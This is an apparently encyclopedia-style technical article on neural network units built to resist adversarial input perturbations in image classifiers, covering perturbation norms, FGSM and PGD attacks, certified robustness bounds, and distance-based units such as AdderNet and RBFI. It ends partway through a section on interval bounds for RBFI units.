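# Neural network units designed to resist adversarial input perturbations

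## What an adversarial perturbation is and how resistance is measured

A unit, or artificial neuron, is a function with learned parameters that turns a vector of inputs into one number, and a neural network consists of many such units arranged in layers. Most networks rely on linear units, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and usually pass the sum through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An attacker can exploit this sum by shifting each of several thousand inputs by a tiny amount in the direction that increases it. The effects add up, so the output can change a lot even though no single input has changed noticeably.

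Some researchers try to make networks resist adversarial perturbations by changing their units. Their designs include units that compute the distance between the input and a learned point, units that sort their inputs or pick out the largest, and linear layers constrained not to amplify changes in their input. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Evaluating it requires a definition of a "small" change and a measure of how well a network withstands one.

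### Scores, perturbations and budgets

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change δ such that the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple example, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, each in the most harmful direction, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

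Three norms measure the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ that the attacker may use, in a stated norm.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 instead gives a perturbation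 with a norm of 1 in all three cases. This second perturbation is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget but smaller than the first in ℓ2 and ℓ1, so a robustness claim is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

The case for ℓ∞ rests partly on how digital images are captured and stored. Eight-bit storage discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes that small. This argument does not cover much larger budgets such as 8/255, which rest on the looser idea that a person would still see the same picture. The norms are convenient but probably poor approximations of what people notice.

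### Two basic attacks

In both standard attacks, the attacker knows the network's parameters and uses its loss. Training minimizes this loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low score.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value rises. Then the attacker adds ε to every value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every value whose gradient is negative:

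x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Finally, the attacker clips any value outside the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately. If the loss were linear around x, its change would be the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding pixel change. Each term is largest when the pixel changes by the full amount allowed in the direction of its gradient, however small the gradient entry is. FGSM therefore finds the worst perturbation in the budget for a linear model. A deep network's gradient describes the loss only near x, so a single full-sized step can miss the worst perturbation.

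Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the jump by many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it in this form:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a signed step of a small size α.
3. Project the result back into the budget: if any value now differs from its original by more than ε, move it back to the limit.
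4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows.

The attack succeeds if any run ends in a wrong class. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8 levels.

An attacker who uses more computation can fool the same network more often. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It classified 95.6% of the images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts.

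The same researchers also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, PGD perturbs each training image, and the network learns to classify the perturbed version correctly. This changes the training data but not the units. Distance units, sorting units and constrained linear layers instead change the network's computation. A network can use both approaches.

### Bounds from above and from below

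Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. It can rarely be computed for ordinary networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recall in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that determining exactly whether such a perturbation exists for a single input is NP-hard. Hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

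Accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each adversarial input found proves that the classifier fails on that image, but an attack may miss one that a better search would find. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that was still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a 2. The bound can be very loose when the network's gradients mislead the attacker, a failure known as gradient masking.

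Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because practical proof methods use approximations that can fail to certify an input that is in fact safe.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are upper and lower bounds on a network's true robust accuracy, and sometimes they are close. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 68.38% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and 65.20% certified, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Its robust accuracy on those test images must therefore lie within a range of about three points. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 72.41% under attack but about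 0% certified, because the proof program failed on each of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The second network may well be more robust, but these figures can't settle the question because its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 0 and 72%.

### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

There is a much cheaper kind of proof for networks whose output cannot change quickly. Write F(x) for the vector of all the scores. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

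‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

with the same norm on both sides. In words, the scores never change by more than L times the change in the input. A network with L = 1, called a 1-Lipschitz network, never enlarges a perturbation in that norm.

Suppose that the margin at x is M and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. No score can then move by more than Lε. At worst the winning score falls by Lε while a rival rises by Lε, which shrinks the gap between them by 2Lε. The winner stays ahead as long as 2Lε < M, so the prediction is fixed for every perturbation smaller than

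M / (2L) in the ℓ∞ norm.

In ℓ2 the argument gains a little, because the bound now applies to the length of the whole vector of score changes. If the winner falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² can be at most (Lε)². Under that restriction the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2·Lε. The prediction is therefore fixed for every perturbation smaller than

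M / (√2·L) in the ℓ2 norm,

a result that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved and used for training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the version for every ℓp norm. In ℓ1 it gives M/L, since there the winner and the rival have to share a single allowance of Lε.

For example, suppose the two highest scores are −0.20 and −0.36, and L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Negative scores are normal in the networks from *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021), because each score is the negative of a distance-based output and the network predicts the class with the smallest output. The margin is 0.16, so the certified radius is 0.16 / 2 = 0.08. At exactly that distance, the worst case is a tie, with both scores at −0.28. On the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can move every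 colour value by up to 20 levels at once without changing the prediction, which covers a budget of 8/255. If L were 10, the same scores would guarantee only 2 levels.

The margin alone therefore does not show whether a classifier is robust. Brau and colleagues report that a standard network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

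Once L is known, the certificate takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, but a useful L is hard to find. Constants multiply when layers follow one another, so the product over all layers is always a valid choice, but for an ordinary network it tends to be far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed such a bound for a small image classifier with standard training. The median certified radius was 0.012 in ℓ2, while the adversarial perturbations that an attack found had a median size of 0.97. After they trained the same architecture to keep its margins large relative to L, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Many robust designs avoid estimating L by building every layer with a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth, though training must still produce large enough margins.

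### Interval bound propagation

For networks without a useful Lipschitz constant, the usual fast proof is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each input value x by an interval, from x − ε to x + ε for an ℓ∞ budget, and computes for every unit an interval that must contain its output. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b sends the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing function such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. The intervals are valid but often much too wide, because IBP does not track how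 units depend on one another. For example, if one unit outputs x, another outputs −x and a third adds them, the true sum is always 0, but IBP gives an interval from −2ε to 2ε. Training can remove much of this excess width. When Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its own intervals narrow at a budget of 8/255, IBP showed that its error under attack was at most 68.44%, and a solver that needed far more computation lowered that bound only to 67.96%. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods of 2026 still use these intervals.

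### What a certificate guarantees

All of these proofs show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog and that prediction is certified, it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited certified radius at every input but is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that the network also classifies correctly, which requires true labels that are unavailable when the network is in use. Without those labels, a certificate can still show that an image that may have been tampered with would have received the same label before tampering, whether or not that label was correct, provided the image's certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget.

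Published percentages can also overstate resistance. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they report results for. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse in every comparison. The individual proofs remain valid, but the percentage overstates what to expect on new images. A proof also depends on the program that carries it out. A common way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a published certifier declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images safe at a budget of 1.58, even though adversarial inputs existed within that budget.

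## How linear units and distance units respond to small input changes

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum w·x + b and an attacker may change every input by at most ε. As with FGSM on a linear model, the worst perturbation moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the whole sum rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their 2014 explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have an average size of m, the change is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They argued that deep networks were too linear, whereas earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the networks' extreme non-linearity.

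Random noise of the same size does far less damage because the random changes mostly cancel. Take 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation raises the sum by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. If every input instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the standard deviation of the change is only 0.14. Random noise also gives less protection when used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with random noise and another on FGSM images. The network trained with noise misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for the network trained on FGSM images.

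Extending this argument to deep networks takes a further step, because they are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose ReLU and similar functions because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. They also moved an image of a digit steadily along its FGSM direction and plotted a network's ten class scores, which changed in a few straight segments. This is good evidence that the argument applies to the networks they tested, though it doesn't show that linearity is the only cause of their vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

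The growth with n also depends on the size of the weights. Designers commonly start training with weights of about 1/√n to keep a layer's outputs on the same scale as its inputs, and ‖w‖₁ then grows with √n instead of n. Robustness also depends on the data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that every accurate linear classifier is fragile when the average inputs of two classes are close together. If the averages are far apart, an accurate and robust linear classifier may exist, regardless of the number of inputs.

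### Distance to a plane and distance to a point

The inputs x for which w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane. Before any non-linear function is applied, a linear unit's output is the input's distance to this hyperplane multiplied by a constant, with a sign that shows which side the input is on. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For other norms, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses a helpful picture, in which a ball grows around x until it touches the plane. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and in general a corner touches first. Reaching a corner means moving every coordinate by the full radius r, which changes the weighted sum by up to r‖w‖₁. The ℓ∞ distance to the plane is therefore

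|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Suppose the unit with 784 weights of ±0.05 outputs 1. The input is then 0.026 from the plane where the output is zero in ℓ∞ distance, 0.71 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ1. An attacker who may alter every pixel can bring the output to zero by shifting each one by only about 7 of the 255 brightness levels.

A distance unit replaces a linear unit's plane with a learned point c and outputs the distance ‖x − c‖. The inputs that give the same output form a level set around c. In two dimensions, this is a diamond for ℓ1, a circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞; in three dimensions, it is an octahedron, a sphere or a cube. A linear unit's level sets are unbounded parallel planes, so its output can keep growing as x moves away from the training data. A threshold on a distance unit encloses a bounded region.

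Goodfellow and colleagues tested how this difference affects classifiers by comparing a shallow linear classifier with a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose Gaussian units give their highest output at a learned point and fall towards zero away from it. On MNIST, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 caused the linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the images and the RBF network 55.4%. Their average confidence in the wrong answers was 79.3% and 1.2%, respectively. When the inputs were pure random noise, the linear classifier gave some digit a probability above one half in 59.8% of cases, and the RBF network never did. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, so its main advantage was its low confidence in its wrong answers.

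Linear units and distance units are closely related, because the absolute value of a weighted sum is a scaled distance to a plane. In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) argues that ordinary networks tend to learn such distances. The MNIST experiments behind this claim gave mixed results. Forcing the output layer to represent distances substantially improved a ReLU design that otherwise averaged 56% accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of a similar design with absolute values from 96% to 92%. These accuracies are for unperturbed digits, and a distance to a plane is still as vulnerable to coordinated input changes as the weighted sum used to compute it.

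Dividing a weighted sum by ‖w‖₁ would turn it into an ℓ∞ distance to a plane, but the unit would still add up all its inputs. De Alfaro (2018) considered this option in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* but preferred the ℓ∞ distance to a point.

### Why the ℓ∞ distance responds to one coordinate at a time

Suppose an input x differs from the learned point by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three coordinates, and an attacker increases each difference by 0.1. The ℓ1 distance rises by 0.3, the sum of the three changes, from 0.9 to 1.2. The ℓ2 distance rises from 0.59 to 0.75, and the ℓ∞ distance rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Changing the first coordinate alone would have raised the ℓ∞ distance by the same amount.

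The partial derivatives show the same pattern in any number of dimensions:

- For ℓ1, every coordinate that differs from the learned point has a derivative of +1 or −1, so all the small changes add up.
- For ℓ2, each coordinate has the derivative (xᵢ − cᵢ)/‖x − c‖₂. Coordinates count in proportion to their difference from the learned point, but they still add up.
- For ℓ∞, the coordinate with the largest difference has a derivative of +1 or −1 and all others have 0, except where several tie for the largest.

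A larger perturbation can change which coordinate has the largest difference. Even so, the ℓ∞ distance can't change by more than ε, because no single difference changes by more than ε.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes its distance to a fixed point by at most the norm of δ. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, the perturbation can have an ℓ1 norm of 784 × 0.1 = 78.4, an ℓ2 norm of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. These are the worst-case changes for the three distance units, compared with 3.92 for the weighted sum. The ℓ1 unit changes by the maximum amount whenever all inputs move away from the learned point, but the ℓ2 unit does so only if x is equally far from the learned point in every coordinate.

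Comparing the raw changes exaggerates the contrast, because the units' outputs have different scales. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 distance can reach 784, the ℓ2 distance 28 and the ℓ∞ distance 1, while the weighted sum has a range of 39.2. In all four cases, the worst-case change is one tenth of the full range.

The units differ in how much of that range ordinary images use. A weighted sum or an ℓ1 distance pools hundreds of pixels, whose variations partly cancel or average out, so its output for typical images may occupy only a small part of the range. An attacker who coordinates changes to all the pixels can then easily push the output outside that part. A single pixel can move an ℓ∞ distance across its entire range, so its outputs for ordinary images can differ by amounts that are large compared with ε. This also makes the unit vulnerable to attacks that change a single pixel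 by a large amount. Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 can move an ℓ∞ distance by as much as 1, its full range, but moves an ℓ1 distance by at most 1 out of 784.

### The sensitivity of a single unit

De Alfaro defines a unit's sensitivity as the largest change in its output per unit of ε, at the worst input and as ε approaches zero. Near any point where a function is smooth, it behaves like a weighted sum with its partial derivatives as the weights. Its sensitivity is therefore the largest sum, over all inputs, of the absolute values of its partial derivatives.

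For a ReLU unit with a positive output, the derivatives with respect to the inputs are the weights, so the sensitivity is ‖w‖₁. A sigmoid unit passes its weighted sum z through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4, so the sensitivity there is ‖w‖₁/4.

A Gaussian unit outputs exp(−t²), where t is a scaled distance between the input x and a learned point, with a scaling factor uᵢ ≥ 0 for each coordinate. Its sensitivity depends on how fast the output changes with t and how fast t changes with x.

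The slope of exp(−t²) has magnitude 2t·exp(−t²). This is zero at the learned point, rises to a maximum of √(2/e), or about 0.858, at t = 1/√2, and then falls toward zero.

In the ℓ2 version, t is the Euclidean length of the vector with entries uᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). Moving every input by ε moves this vector a distance of ε‖u‖₂, so t can change by up to that amount, and the sensitivity is √(2/e)·‖u‖₂. In the ℓ∞ version, t is the largest of the values uᵢ|xᵢ − cᵢ|. It can change by at most ε times the largest scaling factor, so the sensitivity is √(2/e)·max u.

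This ℓ∞ version is de Alfaro's RBFI unit. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019) renamed it MWD. The table compares the units for 784 inputs, with weights of ±0.05 and all scaling factors equal to 1.

| Unit | Sensitivity to ℓ∞ changes | Value with 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ‖w‖₁ | 39.2 |
| Sigmoid | ‖w‖₁ / 4 | 9.8 |
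| ℓ1 distance | n | 784 |
| ℓ2 distance | √n | 28 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, ℓ2 | √(2/e) · ‖u‖₂ | 24.0 |
| Gaussian, ℓ∞ (RBFI) | √(2/e) · max u | 0.86 |

De Alfaro's printed formula for the RBFI unit, (2/e)·max u², is the square of the result derived here. The square appears to be a slip in the text. For a four-layer RBFI network with scaling factors of at most 3, de Alfaro reports a sensitivity bound of 43.72. Multiplying the unsquared formula over four layers gives (0.858 × 3)⁴ ≈ 43.8, whereas the squared formula would give about 1,920.

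### Why layers of ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance units amplify perturbations

The output of a single ℓ1 distance unit never changes by more than the ℓ1 norm of the input perturbation, and the same holds for an ℓ2 distance unit and the ℓ2 norm. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network of such units need not be 1-Lipschitz in the same norm, because a layer has many outputs and their changes add up.

Suppose a layer has two distance units that share the learned point (0, 0). Moving the input from (1, 0) to (2, 0) is a perturbation of size 1 in every norm. Both outputs rise from 1 to 2, so the output vector changes by (1, 1), which has size 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. A layer of k distance units can multiply the size of a perturbation by k in ℓ1 and by √k in ℓ2, but never increases it in ℓ∞.

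The possible enlargement multiplies with each layer, so three layers of 512 units each could enlarge a perturbation by a factor of more than 11,000 in ℓ2 and 134 million in ℓ1. Dividing each ℓ2 layer's outputs by √k would restore the guarantee, but it would also shrink, at every layer, any difference between images that affects only a few units. Networks made entirely of ℓ∞ distance units avoid both problems because the ℓ∞ norm of a layer's change is the largest change in any one unit.

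### AdderNet: ℓ1 distance units in practice

The best-known network of ℓ1 distance units had nothing to do with robustness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *AdderNet*, wanted image classifiers that run cheaply on phones and cameras, where multiplication costs more than addition. They replaced the weighted sums in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, with

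output = −(|x₁ − w₁| + |x₂ − w₂| + … + |xₙ − wₙ|),

where w is now the learned point. This needs only additions and subtractions. The resulting network reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The sensitivity argument alone suggests that AdderNet should be very fragile. A typical filter in a large network covers 3 × 3 positions and 512 channels, or 4,608 inputs, so its output can change by 4,608ε. However, AdderNet follows each distance layer with batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stable and Robust AdderNets*, measured a standard deviation of about 267 in one layer late in training, so this division can remove much of the amplification. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AdderNet has no guaranteed robustness even to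 ℓ1 perturbations, with or without batch normalization.

Dong and colleagues attacked AdderNets, which replace weighted sums with ℓ1 distances, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A 20-layer AdderNet classified 91.7% of unperturbed images correctly, but none after seven steps of PGD. The accuracy of a 32-layer version fell from 92.5% to 0.11%, while that of a standard convolutional network of the same depth fell to 0.01%. Using ℓ1 distances gave practically no protection against the attack.

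The same researchers then raised the 32-layer AdderNet's accuracy under this attack to 59.7% without adversarial training. They normalized the weights and, at test time, had batch normalization subtract the average of the current batch of test images instead of the usual average stored during training. They reasoned that an ℓ1 unit multiplies each small input change by +1 or −1, whatever the size of its weights, so an attack should shift many outputs by similar amounts. Subtracting the batch average should then remove the shift.

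There is good reason to doubt that this figure reflects real robustness. Dong and colleagues report in their supplement that accuracy under the same attack was 0.08% when the network kept the weight normalization but used the stored average instead of the current batch's. The protection therefore depends on the current batch, and the attack perturbed every image in it. If an attacker altered only one image in a batch of 96, the average would barely move and would probably cancel little of the perturbation. Another attack, RFGSM, reduced accuracy from 59.7% to 39.8% at the same budget, so seven steps of PGD had missed many adversarial inputs.

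When training AdderNet, Chen and colleagues do not use the true derivative of the ℓ1 distance with respect to an input, which is +1 or −1. They substitute the difference between the input and the learned value, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. An attack that reuses the training code follows this substitute and may miss harmful directions. Spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, are also trained with substitute gradients and have had a similar problem. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed stronger attacks and found that earlier tests had significantly overestimated these networks' robustness.

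Researchers have remained interested in AdderNet mostly for its efficiency. *Universal Adder Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts its goal of saving energy with the certified robustness of ℓ∞ distance networks. *Secure and Efficient Lᵖ-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025) considers AdderNet because it avoids most multiplications.

### Why a smaller bound need not mean a more robust network

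De Alfaro extends the sensitivity formulas to whole networks by working forward from the inputs, which each start with a bound of 1. A ReLU unit's bound is the sum of its inputs' bounds, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. An RBFI unit's bound is 0.858 times the largest product of an input's bound and its scaling factor. For four-layer MNIST networks of equal size, the resulting bounds were about 275,000 for ReLU, 1.87 million for sigmoid and 43.72 for RBFI.

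A further experiment undermines the idea that these figures explain why RBFI networks resisted de Alfaro's attacks much better. De Alfaro added the bound to the training loss as a penalty, so that training would reduce it. Depending on the strength of the penalty, the ReLU networks ended with bounds between 215 and 986. FGSM, the simplest attack, still broke them, and stronger penalties stopped the networks from learning at all. An RBFI network with scaling factors of up to 10 had a bound of 1,073, which a small penalty reduced to 232. That network regained most of its resistance to PGD, even though its bound was slightly higher than the most heavily penalized ReLU network's.

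One reason is that the bound is not adjusted for the scale of the scores. Dividing all the weights and biases in a ReLU network's last layer by 1,000 would reduce a bound of 275,000 to 275. Every score would shrink by the same factor, so the predictions and adversarial examples would stay the same. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by shrinking the scores, without making the network more robust. An RBFI network's outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so its bound is on a different scale from a ReLU network's.

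The bound also assumes that the attacker can achieve the worst case for every unit at once. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem when they penalized ‖w‖₁ in the first layer of an MNIST network. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the perturbation size they used successfully in adversarial training, left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but brought no benefit. They concluded that such penalties overestimate the damage an attacker can do, especially in deep networks, because a single perturbation usually can't align with all the weight vectors.

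Even the RBFI network's bound of 43.72 guarantees robustness only to very small perturbations. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at most 1 and the certified radius is at most 1 / (2 × 43.72) ≈ 0.011. This is fewer than 3 of the 255 brightness levels, whereas de Alfaro's main results concern perturbations of about 76 levels.

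## Gaussian units based on the largest coordinate difference

David Broomhead and David Lowe of Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment introduced radial basis function (RBF) networks in 1988, according to IEEE's *Radial basis function networks*. These networks have one layer of distance units, usually Gaussian, and a final layer that computes weighted sums of their outputs. *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, by Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, describes the two steps of traditional training. First, a clustering algorithm places each unit's learned point, or centre, among the training inputs. Then a linear fit finds the final layer's weights.

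This method is hard to extend to many layers. Hryniowski and Wong (*DeepLABNet*) attribute the declining interest in RBF networks to the difficulty of building them stably into deep networks. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, 2018) think researchers dismissed deep versions too quickly because of a supposed vanishing-gradient problem, in which the gradients used for training shrink to almost zero.

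In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, though with far less confidence than the 60.6% it averaged on unperturbed ones. The high error rate is less surprising if all the Gaussians have the same width, because the network then picks the class with the nearest centre, and the boundary between two centres in ℓ2 distance is a plane. The boundaries between classes are therefore flat, as in a linear classifier, and only the confidence behaves differently.

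A single centre also represents a digit poorly, because the same digit moved a few pixels sideways can be far from it in ℓ2 distance. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, since more layers might have fixed this. Every model that suppressed its outputs strongly enough to resist adversarial perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data.

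### Limiting where a linear unit is active

Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, tried to keep the easy training of linear units while limiting their reach. A Finite Gaussian Neuron computes the output of an ordinary unit and multiplies it by

g = exp(−‖x − c‖₂² / σ²),

where c is a learned centre and σ a learned width. Near the centre, g is close to 1 and the unit behaves as usual. Far away, its output fades to zero. In networks with several layers, each unit also multiplies g by the largest such factor in the previous layer, so a layer that falls silent silences everything after it.

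An existing network is easy to convert. Its weights stay the same, and the widths start out large enough that its outputs on the training data don't change. Further training with a penalty on σ² then shrinks the region where each unit is active.

On MNIST, Grezes retrained a converted network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) under a strong penalty. It still classified over 97% of unseen digits correctly, and FGSM never produced a confident wrong answer. However, the network's outputs were all zero at every attack budget tested, even when the attack changed pixels by only one brightness level. Grezes counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong class a probability above one half, so all-zero outputs counted as resistance. By robust accuracy, the network failed on those images, because a barely visible change stopped it from giving the correct answer.

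A harder test used a convolutional network that recognizes single spoken words. PGD fooled the converted and retrained versions as reliably as the original. Grezes concluded that changing the units will probably not be enough against such attacks. That may be too pessimistic about units in general, because the Finite Gaussian Neuron still sums all its weighted inputs wherever it is active, and a slightly altered recording stays inside that region. Grezes also briefly tested other norms in the Gaussian factor and found no consistent difference, as one would expect if the weighted sum is the main weakness.

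### The RBFI unit

The RBFI unit, which de Alfaro introduced in 2018, has no weighted sum. Its output is

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²).

Here w is the centre, not a list of weights, and u holds one scaling factor for each input. The unit squares the scaled differences between the input and w, keeps only the largest square, z, and outputs exp(−z).

The output is at least one half inside a box that extends 0.83/uᵢ from the centre in each direction along coordinate i. For a scaling factor uᵢ of 3, this distance is 0.28, so the corresponding pixel must be fairly close to its centre value. For a factor of 0.01, it is 83, far beyond the range of any pixel, so that input has practically no effect on the output. A single unit can therefore cover a large part of the input space if its output depends on only some of the pixels.

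The unit resembles an AND gate because its output is close to 1 only if every input with a large scaling factor is close to its centre value. De Alfaro also uses the complement, 1 minus this output, which is close to 1 if at least one such input is far from its centre value. The complement acts as an OR gate if all centre values are 0, since it responds when any input is high, and as a NAND gate if they are all 1, since it responds when any input is low. De Alfaro called it an OR unit, and Agrawal and colleagues later compared it to a NAND gate.

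The choice between AND and OR units made little difference to accuracy in networks with layers of 64, 64, 64 and 10 units. Average accuracy ranged from 93.3% with AND units throughout to 93.7% with OR units throughout. De Alfaro had expected alternating layers to work best, because circuit designers often alternate AND and OR gates, and had no good explanation for the result. However, a short calculation shows that hidden AND and OR layers are interchangeable. If a hidden unit outputs 1 − y instead of y, the next layer can change the corresponding centre value from w to 1 − w. The difference between input and centre then changes only in sign, and squaring removes the sign. Only the type of the final layer can therefore matter. De Alfaro's results for layers of 128, 128 and 10 units fit this well. Networks ending in OR units averaged 94.9% or 95.0%, and those ending in AND units 94.2% or 94.3%,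 regardless of the types of the hidden layers.

During training, de Alfaro kept each scaling factor between 0.01 and 3 and each centre value between 0 and 1. The lower limit on the scaling factors stops a training step from overshooting into negative numbers, whose sign has no effect. The upper limit restricts how steeply the output can change. De Alfaro chose 3 because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With a scaling factor of 3, the output of a unit centred on 0 drops from 1 to 0.44 when a pixel rises to 0.3, which is enough to tell ink from background. The range for the centres matches that of the pixel values and the previous layer's outputs.

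These units need pseudogradients, substitutes for the true gradient, to train well. With them, a deeper network with layers of 128 units could still be trained, reaching 95.5% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for ReLU. A sigmoid network trained in the same way stayed at 11.2%, about the level of random guessing. The smoother ℓ2 version of the Gaussian unit was harder to train than the ℓ∞ version, especially in deep networks, although De Alfaro had expected it to be easier.

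### From input intervals to an output interval

The interval method for linear layers needs a new rule for RBFI units. Since exp(−z) falls as z rises, the largest square gives the smallest exponential. The unit's output is therefore the minimum of n separate Gaussians, each of which depends on one input:

output = minᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ), where gᵢ(xᵢ) = exp(−(uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²).

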